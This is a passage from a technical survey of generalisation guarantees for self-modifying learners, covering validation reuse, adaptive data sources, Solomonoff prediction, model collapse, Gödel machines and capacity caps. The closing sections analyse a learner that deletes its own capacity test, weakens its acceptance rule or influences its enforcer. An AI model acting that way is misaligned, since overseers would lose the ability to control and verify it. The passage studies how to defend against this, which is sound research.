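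None of these experiments separates the effect of reusing the validation data from the effects of ordinary noise and repeated testing. In the forest-cover experiment with 2,000 examples, testing each candidate at the 5% significance level reduced the false acceptances from 75 to 4, and dividing the 5% among all tests reduced them to zero. Neither rule corrects for reuse, so most of the errors probably came from accepting gains without a significance test. The majority-vote example shows that a learner can do far worse if it exploits the answers systematically. An agent that gets better at raising its validation score may come closer to doing this, and a significance test that ignores reuse would then not be enough.

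## When the learner influences its own data

Acceptance tests, like the capacity and code-length bounds, mostly rely on independent examples from a fixed source. A self-modifying learner can violate this assumption without changing its hypothesis class or description language. It may choose which examples people label, train on its own outputs, or act in ways that change what it observes later.

### Where the proofs fail

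Suppose a spam filter errs on 30% of borderline emails and 1% of the rest. If 10% of emails are borderline, its risk is 3.9%. If the filter requests labels only for emails that aren't borderline, its error rate on the labelled emails will be about 1%, however many it collects. Hoeffding's inequality still keeps the empirical risk close to its expected value, but that value is now 1% rather than the true risk of 3.9%. This failure affects even a single hypothesis fixed in advance, so neither a capacity cap nor an honest code length can prevent it.

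When a learner trains on its own outputs, the inputs may still be random draws, but earlier versions of the learner produce some of the labels. The empirical risk then partly measures agreement with those versions. In the extreme case, a filter tested on its own labels has zero measured error. The examples are also no longer independent, because their labels depend on the data the earlier versions learned from.

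If the learner's actions change the source of its data, a bound that was valid for the old source may not hold for the new one. For example, when spammers rewrite their emails to get past a filter, they change the filter's risk. The proof of the capacity bound swaps examples between the real sample and an imaginary second one, and this step fails if the second sample has to represent emails written in response to the filter.

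Wang and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. Their guarantees hold under additional i.i.d. draws, splits declared in advance, and subsampling that ignores the labels. If the selection of data depends on the labels or on the validation set, they require a statistical correction.

### A source that bisects the interval

Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which label a number $x$ positive if $x \ge a$, have VC dimension 1 and are easy to learn from i.i.d. data. A learner can predict "positive" for every number at or above the smallest positive example so far. It makes a mistake only when a new example is the smallest positive one yet. The probability of this on the $t$-th example is at most $1/t$, so the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds is below ten.

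Suppose instead that the source responds to the learner. It presents 1/2 and gives the opposite of the label the learner predicts. If the label given is "negative", the threshold must lie above 1/2, and otherwise it lies at or below 1/2. The source then presents the midpoint of the remaining interval and does the same. Some threshold always fits all the labels given, but the learner is wrong in all 10,000 rounds. Even a learner that guesses at random is wrong half the time.

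The Littlestone dimension replaces VC dimension in this setting. It is defined using a mistake tree, in which each node is a point and its two branches are the possible labels. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis gives all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no deepest one. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, because any shattered set of points gives a shattered tree with the same point at every node of a level. For thresholds, the tree of midpoints can be extended to any depth, so the dimension is infinite.

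*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts Littlestone's proof that this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee when some hypothesis in the class fits every label. A source can force that many mistakes by moving down the tree and giving each point the label the learner didn't predict. The learner can stay within the limit by splitting the remaining hypotheses by their label for each new point and predicting the label of the group with the higher dimension. If the remaining hypotheses have dimension $d$, the two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees at the new point would give a tree of depth $d+1$. Every mistake therefore leaves a group of lower dimension.

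An infinite class can still have a small Littlestone dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of rules that each label exactly one real number positive. The dimension is 1, because a learner can predict "negative" until its first mistake, which reveals the rule. Limited precision also limits the number of mistakes. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes the halving method, which predicts with the majority of the remaining hypotheses and makes at most $\log_2 M$ mistakes for a class of $M$. If numbers have 64 bits, the bisecting source can therefore force at most 64 mistakes.

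Influence over the data can also benefit the learner. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) shows that a learner that picks the points itself can learn thresholds with at most two mistakes. Such a learner can also save labels by bisection. With uniformly distributed inputs, ten labels at successive midpoints are enough for a risk below 0.1%, whereas random sampling needs about 3,000 examples to reach the same accuracy with 95% confidence. The bisection guarantee assumes that the labels follow a threshold exactly, so it would fail with noisy labels.

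A prior can limit mistakes even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Suppose the learner gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-L(h)}$, removes those that contradict an answer, and predicts the label with more remaining weight. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the correct hypothesis has a code of 100 bits, the learner can make at most 100 mistakes, whatever order the examples come in. This limit doesn't apply to the bisecting source, because no threshold with a finite description fits all of its answers.

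### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's theory extends this kind of guarantee to sources that behave randomly. A source is now a program that generates a sequence of bits, where the probabilities for each bit may depend on all earlier ones. Solomonoff's predictor $M$ is a weighted mixture of all such sources, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ for a source $\mu$. If $\mu$ generates the data, the total expected squared error of the predictions satisfies

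$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before bit $t$. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the result with this constant. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. On average, at most about 34,700 predictions can therefore be off by more than 0.1, even in an endless sequence.

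Hirahara and Nanashima explain why the proof does not need independent data. Because $\mu$ is part of the mixture, $M$ gives every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability $\mu$ gives it. The KL divergence from $\mu$ to $M$ is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for a sequence of any length. The chain rule splits this divergence into one term for each prediction given the past, and each term is at least twice the squared error.

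The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that a source may follow a simple pattern for a long time and then switch to a complicated one, in which case $K(\mu)$ includes the description of the switch. The learner doesn't know $K(\mu)$, so it can't use this bound to compute its current error, whereas it could use an Occam bound to do so.

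The prior must also stay fixed. If the learner replaces its prior after some observations, the errors may start to accumulate again. If it does this 100 times, and each new prior gives the true source a weight of at least $2^{-1000}$, each replacement adds 347 to the limit, which reaches about 35,000. If a new prior gives the true source no weight, there is no limit.

### A source that contains the predictor

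Solomonoff's bound covers a source that reacts to a learner if a program can compute the reactions, but it does not cover a source that reacts to $M$ itself. If a source always outputs the bit to which $M$ assigns the lower probability, then $M$ gives every bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, so its total error is infinite. This doesn't contradict the bound, because $M$ is uncomputable and no program can generate the sequence.

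Any learner we can build is computable, so a source that runs a copy of the learner and outputs the opposite of its predictions is an ordinary program. The learner would be wrong about this source every time, although $M$ would learn to predict it.

Reflective oracles offer a theoretical solution. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced them as devices that answer questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult the same device. The oracle may answer randomly in borderline cases. If a source queries the oracle for the bit the predictor considers less likely, the predictor can assign each bit probability one half, and the oracle's random answers make the source behave like a fair coin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses such oracles to solve the "grain-of-truth" problem of finding a class of hypotheses that contains the learner's own behaviour.

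Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, extends the bound to sources that are only partly computable. An example is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern if the odd bits depend in certain ways on its predictions. The reflective predictor learns it. More generally, suppose a program of $K$ bits specifies, for each history, a range in which the probability of the next bit must lie. Kusum proves that the total expected squared distance between the predictions and these ranges is at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}(K+C)$ for some constant $C$, however the source behaves within them. No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle, so the result shows only that a predictor can be part of its own environment without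 contradiction.

Hirahara and Nanashima study learners with limited computing time. Their learner predicts any source that runs in time $t$, but it takes time polynomial in $t$ to do so. A source that simulates the learner would generally exceed the time limit, so the guarantee again excludes it. The result also assumes an efficient method for approximating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Such a method would break the one-way functions that cryptography relies on.

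### Labels from earlier versions

Data can mislead a learner even when no adversary chooses it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives new examples in every round and trains on all the data so far. The inputs are random draws, but with probability $\alpha$ the label comes from the learner's previous version instead of the truth, and the learner isn't told which labels are its own. They prove that a learner that always chooses the hypothesis with the lowest training error can stop improving when $\alpha$ exceeds one half, even for thresholds. Wherever the previous version is wrong, most new labels then repeat its mistake, so correcting it would raise the training error.

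A similar change occurs at $\alpha = 1/2$ when the learner estimates an average. If every estimate is the mean of all data so far, its variance after $t$ rounds shrinks like $1/t$ for $\alpha \le 1/2$ and like $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$ above that. When all later data come from the learner's own estimates, the variance rises towards $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its value after the first round, so the learner would do better to keep its first estimate.

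The problem lies partly in the training method. Ignoring computing time, Amin and colleagues construct other algorithms whose risk tends to zero for any class of finite VC dimension, as long as some true labels keep arriving. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) shows how a learner can recognise some of these true labels, since a label that no earlier version of the learner would have given must be true.

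For thresholds, the learner can start by predicting "negative" everywhere and extend its positive region only when a "positive" label falls outside it. Such a label must be genuine, because every earlier version of the learner predicts "negative" there. If the inputs are i.i.d., this learner makes on the order of $\log T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds. If an adversary chooses both the inputs and which old labels to replay, any learner's worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, rather than to the logarithm of that number as in the ordinary setting. Even a finite Littlestone dimension doesn't guarantee few mistakes against such an adversary.

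Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe training each model only on the previous model's outputs as a random walk whose steps shrink as the sample grows. They find that, when the estimates are unbiased, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to stop the model from drifting away. The larger samples limit the drift but add no new information about the original source.

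### Partial repairs

Martingale bounds replace independence with the weaker requirement that the learner commits to each prediction before it sees the answer. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss in round $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $r_t$ be its expected value given everything that happened before. The differences $r_t - \ell_t$ average zero given the past, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

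$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin for 10,000 rounds is 0.012, the same as for a single hypothesis on i.i.d. data. The inequality holds for any self-modifications and any source, including the bisecting one, but it covers only the conditions the learner has already encountered, so it can't be used to predict future error on a source that keeps changing.

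If the examples are i.i.d., online-to-batch conversion turns this into a statement about new data, where $r_t$ is the risk of the version that made the prediction in round $t$. If the learner makes ten mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the average risk of its versions is at most 1.3%, and so is the expected risk of a version picked at random. The learner may modify itself after every example, with no cap on capacity or penalty for code length. This needs much less data than testing every change separately because it bounds only the average risk, not the risk of each version.

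Importance weighting corrects for the learner's choice of examples. If the learner requests a label for input $x$ with probability $q(x)$, it multiplies the loss on that example by $1/q(x)$, and the expected weighted loss equals the risk again. The spam filter could request labels for all borderline emails and for one in 20 of the others. Errors on the others would count 20 times. Out of 10,000 emails, it would need about 1,450 labels. The basic Hoeffding margin grows from 0.012 to 0.24 because a single loss can now be as large as 20. A bound that uses the variance would give about 0.013 if the variance were known.

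The learner must know each $q(x)$, and none may be zero, because no weight can correct for emails that the filter never sends for labelling. Weighting can also adapt old data to a new source if the learner knows how much more or less common each input has become and the correct labels haven't changed.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for data sources that respond to a deployed model. They assume that changing the model's parameters by a distance $r$ shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon r$. They also assume that the loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ as the parameters change, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeatedly retraining on the distribution that the last model produced converges to a stable model, which is optimal for the data it produces. When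 $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 1/2$, each round at least halves the distance to this model.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one, because another model might lead to a source that is easier to predict. The convergence result also assumes that the learner has access to the exact distribution in each round, so with finite samples it needs enough fresh data after each deployment. The conditions on the loss exclude most neural networks. A coding agent that rewrites its tools may also change its surroundings abruptly, which would violate the limit on $\varepsilon$.

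### Tests of models trained on their own data

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports experiments with a language model of four billion weights that wrote its own training tasks. A code interpreter supplied the answers, so the model chose the inputs but didn't generate the labels. Three copies trained separately for three generations and were then tested on 889 new problems that the original model had not solved.

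| Generation | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| 2 | 60 | 63 | 49 |
| 3 | 67 | 83 | 59 |

From the second generation to the third, the copies together gained 103 problems and lost 66, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce ($p = 0.003$). Adding up the copies can hide that they improved at different times, so a follow-up trained four new lines of models and judged each separately. Across all four lines, the third step gained 97 problems and lost 76, which is weaker evidence ($p = 0.06$).

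Because the test problems played no part in training, they can show that the models learned to solve new problems of this kind. The original model had solved none of these problems, so they can't be used to check whether the models lost abilities they began with.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) looks for such losses. In one experiment, a model trained for three rounds on its own majority answers, so its errors could enter the labels. Its average accuracy on problems of medium difficulty rose from 55.0% to 58.6% and then 60.5%, before falling to 59.0%. By the end, it had learned 145 problems and lost 88 compared with the start, and the number lost had risen in every round. Some problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance whenever a model is retested, so the study compares these counts with those of a model that received no training. An average on held-out problems can be a valid estimate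 of risk without showing that the model has lost many problems.

A held-out test also evaluates only the version of the model that was tested. In a single run reported in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model with seven billion weights learned to write programs by reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A test at step 50 would not have revealed the coming fall. Test data collected before deployment also cannot measure how users or spammers will respond to the model, because it does not yet include their responses.

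## Whether the learner can check the conditions itself

Fresh data can show how well one finished candidate performs, but not whether later changes will keep the learner's bounds valid. Before each change, a learner could try to prove that its bounds will stay valid, much like the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*.

### A rewrite that waits for a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two parts. One interacts with the outside world, for instance by an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are assumed to be true and describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, its environment, the rules of probability and its utility function, such as the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

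The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program now gives higher expected utility than continuing with the current one. Once it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace all of the old one, including the searcher. Continuing would mean searching for other rewrites, so the proof also covers every alternative the machine might have found later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

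To find proofs, the machine tries short programs that write them. It gives each program a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program of $l$ bits would find the proof in $f$ steps, the whole search takes on the order of $2^l f$ steps. The factor $2^l$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, but it is about a trillion for a program of only 40 bits.

A correct proof also helps only if the utility function rewards the right thing. Wang and colleagues model learners that accept a change only with a formal proof that it immediately raises their utility. Suppose this utility rewards fitting the current data and adds a bonus for capacity. If some edit can always add capacity without worsening the fit, the learner can correctly prove that each such edit raises its utility, and its VC dimension grows without limit.

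### Sampling assumptions as axioms

Suppose a predictor, fixed in advance, errs on 1,000 of 10,000 examples. A Gödel machine can turn the observed contents of its memory into theorems, so it can prove that it counted 1,000 errors. It needs an axiom about the environment to prove anything about the next example.

Suppose the axioms allow a source that supplies these 10,000 examples and afterwards only examples that the predictor gets wrong. The axioms could then all be true while the predictor's future error rate is 100%, so no sound proof from the axioms and the observed errors can show that this rate is at most 12%. If the axioms state that the examples are i.i.d., the machine can derive Hoeffding's inequality and the bounds that follow from it. Schmidhuber includes assumptions of this kind among the environment axioms, for example that the environment follows an unknown distribution from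 a given set. If such an axiom is false, as it would be for the compounds that chemists pick by hand, the bound can fail even if every step of the proof is correct.

The i.i.d. axiom is generally not enough to justify a rewrite. A generalisation bound limits how often samples are misleading, but the machine has to prove something about expected utility given the one sample it has seen. The new program can do well on a test and still be worse on some possible sources, so the machine also needs axioms about how probable different sources are. Suppose these axioms imply that a candidate is equally likely to raise or lower accuracy by two percentage points, and that it passes a test 90% of the time if it is better and 5% of the time if it is worse. A candidate that passes is then better with probability 95%, and its expected gain is 1.8 points. Wu and colleagues' SGM replaces the proof with a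 statistical test and needs no such prior, but it gives up the comparison with everything the machine might have done instead.

### Questions that no program can settle in general

Gödel proved that any consistent system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore any improvement it can't prove, however useful.

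By Rice's theorem, if some programs compute a function with a certain property and others don't, no program can decide in every case which ones do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether an edited learner will ever leave its permitted family of hypotheses. For any program $P$, we could write a learner that runs $P$ and then outputs a hypothesis outside that family. This learner leaves the family if and only if $P$ halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

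A checker may still work if it doesn't have to decide every case. It can accept only the edits it can prove safe, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem deals with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Capacity is just as hard to check. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) builds a hypothesis class from an arbitrary program $P$. The inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each hypothesis labels finitely many of them positive. If $P$ halts after $K$ steps, every input from $K$ onwards must be negative, so the class shatters the first $K$ inputs and no larger set, and its VC dimension is $K$. If $P$ never halts, the VC dimension is infinite. A learner can compute any label by running $P$ for a limited number of steps, but a program that could always tell whether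 such a class has finite VC dimension would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Caro builds another class from a system of axioms $F$. A hypothesis can label an input positive only if the input encodes two theorems of $F$ that contradict each other. If $F$ is consistent, there are no such inputs, and the class contains a single hypothesis that labels everything negative. If $F$ is inconsistent, the VC dimension is infinite. A proof in $F$ that the VC dimension is finite would thus prove that $F$ is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent $F$ can't prove its own consistency. A learner that reasons in a consistent $F$ and requires a proof of finite capacity would have to reject this class, even though it contains only one hypothesis.

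*On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) shows how much a program can learn about a VC dimension by searching. To confirm that the dimension is at least $d$, the program can look for $d$ points and hypotheses that label them in all $2^d$ ways. To confirm that it is below $d$, the program would have to rule out every set of $d$ points, which never ends if there are infinitely many points. Confirming that the dimension is finite is harder still, because the program would have to find a $d$ for which this endless check succeeds.

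The arithmetic hierarchy ranks questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. Calvert (2014), in *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, studies classes that include half-spaces and polygons with computable boundaries. Points are now infinite sequences of bits, and even confirming that a point belongs to a set may take forever, which adds another alternation. Calvert proves that deciding PAC learnability is as hard as any question with three alternating quantifiers, beginning with "there is". Even a device that could solve the halting problem could not decide it.

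If the learner is a program, a finite VC dimension may not be enough to make a class learnable. Sterkenburg examines a class in which hypothesis $s$ labels a program positive if it halts within $s$ steps when given its own code number. The class has VC dimension 1, and the capacity bound holds for every hypothesis in it, but no program can PAC-learn the class. To guarantee learning, Sterkenburg also requires an algorithm that finds the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk.

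A program can always compute the VC dimension of a finite class on finitely many points by trying every subset, but this may take far too long. A class of 1,000 hypotheses can shatter at most nine points, but 1,000 points contain about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ sets of nine. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) shows that, under a common assumption about computational difficulty, even estimating the dimension within a factor of about two takes nearly as long as this kind of search. *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (2025) recounts similar evidence that looking only for small shattered sets would not avoid the difficulty.

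These results assume a complete table of hypotheses and points. Schaefer (1996), in *Deciding the Vapnik-Červonenkis Dimension Is Σ₃ᵖ-Complete*, objects that many classes are too large to write out. He proves that the problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete for classes with a compact description, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. A self-modifying learner would face this version because it has the code of its hypothesis class rather than a table.

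### Checks that work in one direction

A valid capacity bound requires an upper limit on the VC dimension, but a search can confirm only lower limits. The Occam bound requires only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, which is easier to confirm. If a learner runs a 1,000-bit program and its output matches a file of weights, the file's complexity is at most 1,000 bits.

A learner can't prove large lower limits on complexity, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s. Suppose a learner's axioms and proof rules take 10,000 bits to write down, and the learner uses them to prove that a particular string has a complexity above 20,000 bits. A program only slightly longer than 10,000 bits could search through all proofs for the first one with such a conclusion and print the string. The string's complexity would then be far below 20,000 bits, so the proved statement would be false. Almost all strings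 of a million bits have a complexity close to a million, but the learner can't prove this of any one of them. It can therefore establish that its bound is valid, but it can't prove that no much shorter description exists.

A learner can find evidence against the i.i.d. assumption in its data, but it can't prove the assumption true. Comparing a predictor's error rates on the first and second 5,000 examples would almost certainly reveal a rise from 10% to 13%. No test on recorded examples can detect a change that begins with the next one. Any finite sample could also have come from a program that stores the examples and prints them in order. A designer can still make the assumption true for a fixed pool of examples by drawing from the pool at random.

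### Capping the total code length

A designer can also limit capacity by construction. Suppose the designer fixes a language, an interpreter and a time limit, and the acceptance rule rejects any version of the learner whose complete description exceeds $B$ bits. If a program runs out of time, the interpreter returns "negative". If the descriptions form a prefix code, at most $2^B$ hypotheses remain, so the class has VC dimension at most $B$.

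Applying the rule only requires counting bits, not predicting what an edit will do, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this. Sterkenburg's further requirement also holds, at least in principle, because a program could try all the permitted hypotheses and pick the one with the lowest empirical risk.

But the description must include everything that affects predictions and that the learner may have changed in response to the sample, such as weights, prompts, tools and stored notes. If a coding agent can save 10,000 labels in a file and read them later, a cap that doesn't count the file is meaningless.

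For large models the cap is very loose. A billion weights of 4 bits each take 4 billion bits. With a million examples, the Occam formula gives a margin of 37, although no error rate can exceed 1. The margin falls below 1 only after about 1.4 billion examples and reaches 0.1 after about 139 billion. With a VC dimension of 4 billion, Sutherland's capacity bound requires about 6.7 trillion examples for a margin of 0.1. These figures come from allowing every setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would produce.

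The cap is more useful if it covers only what changes after the sample arrives. A designer can freeze the billion weights, if they were trained on other data, and allow 10,000 bits of edits. On a million examples, this gives a margin of 0.06. If a margin of 0.1 is acceptable, the designer could allow about 28,850 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. The cap can rise as more data come in if the designer sets the schedule beforehand.

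### Capacity measures that survive a union

Capping the VC dimension of each architecture (the form of the model without its particular weights) may seem less wasteful. Upper limits on this dimension are sometimes available even when the weights have unlimited precision. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, look for limits that grow only polynomially with the complexity of the rules as written.

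Such limits don't bound everything the learner can reach by switching architectures, as the threshold rules multiplied by memorising functions show. Let $H(Z)$ be the hypothesis class of architecture $Z$, and let $\mathcal{B}(Z)$ be a computable measure of its capacity. Wang and colleagues call this measure envelope-valid if, for every relevant cap $K$,

$$\mathrm{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{Z:\,\mathcal{B}(Z)\le K} H(Z)\Big)\le K.$$

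A learner can obtain a cap on the union by also limiting the length of the architecture's description. If every architecture has VC dimension at most $d$ and a description of at most $L$ bits, there are at most $2^L$ architectures. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, they produce at most $2^L(em/d)^d$ labellings of $m \ge d$ points. They can therefore shatter $m$ points only if

$$m \le L + d\log_2\frac{em}{d}.$$

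For $d = 50$ and $L = 300$, this limits the VC dimension of the whole family to 544. The learner may then switch any number of times, to any architecture of VC dimension at most 50 that it can describe in 300 bits.

An agent that can change its planner, tools and memory at the same time needs a capacity limit that covers every combination of them. Wang and colleagues leave open how to build computable capacity measures that remain valid for such an agent without being too conservative to use. Code length remains valid because lengths add up. For example, ten components of 1,000 bits each take 10,000 bits, plus whatever code connects them. But code length is often very conservative, as in the case of the billion-weight model.

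Wang and colleagues also offer a limit that doesn't involve capacity. It applies to a learner that adjusts its weights by gradient steps, using one random example at a time. Let $M$ be the sum of its step sizes. Let $\Lambda$ limit how fast the loss changes with the weights, $G$ the size of its gradient and $\beta$ how fast the gradient changes. On average over samples, the risk then exceeds the empirical risk by at most

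$$\frac{2\Lambda G}{n}\,M e^{\beta M}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and all the other constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.0005. If $\beta$ is 10 instead, the bound is 4.4, which is too large to be informative. A learner can easily add up its step sizes, but it rarely knows $\beta$ for a large network. The result also requires the schedule of steps to stay the same if one training example is replaced, which excludes many learners that tune their own training.

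### Protecting the acceptance rule

Each of these caps depends on the rule that enforces it. Suppose a learner under the Two-Gate rule proposes a change that lowers its validation error by 20 percentage points and also deletes the capacity test. The new hypothesis class lies inside the permitted family and the gain exceeds the threshold of 15 points, so the rule accepts the change. The next change then faces no cap. Wang and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on gate integrity, which means that the acceptance rule must stay fixed or every permitted change to it must preserve the cap on what the learner can reach. They warn that a learner that maximises its own utility may have a reason to weaken the rule, and they name three ways to prevent this.

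The simplest approach is to make the rule immutable. The protection must cover more than the rule's text, because a learner could also edit the validation data, reset the count of tests, or change the interpreter so that short programs do more. Wu and colleagues therefore protect the evaluator, access to the test data, the test code and the record of the error budget. The protected part can be small, since counting bits and comparing scores take little code. But the learner can't fix any mistakes the designer made in it, such as a cap so low that it blocks good changes or an error in the test.

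Outside enforcement allows such repairs. A person or a separate program keeps the rule and decides which changes to accept. The enforcer can't decide undecidable questions either, so it still needs a simple cap. It can also invalidate the bound by accident. If people see a promising candidate fail and raise the cap to let it in, the permitted family depends on the data, just as if the learner had raised the cap itself. It also remains unclear who checks the enforcer, especially if the learner can influence it.

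The remaining option lets the learner edit the rule, but only with a proof that everything it can reach afterwards stays within the cap. Edits that lower the cap or raise the required gain are easy to verify by comparing two numbers, because they only remove changes that the old rule would have accepted. A learner restricted to such edits could make its rule stricter but never loosen it again. More general edits require a proof about how the rewritten rule will behave, and by Rice's theorem no method can decide this for every rule.

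The Gödel machine takes this approach to its limit, because it has no separate fixed rule. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite already covers all the later rewrites that it affects, so a single level of proof replaces an endless series of checkers. A logical difficulty arises if the successor also acts on proofs. By Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A learner therefore can't justify its successor merely on the grounds that the successor will reason from the same axioms. It needs stronger axioms or a separate argument that the successor will respect the cap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the regress and don't claim to have solved it.
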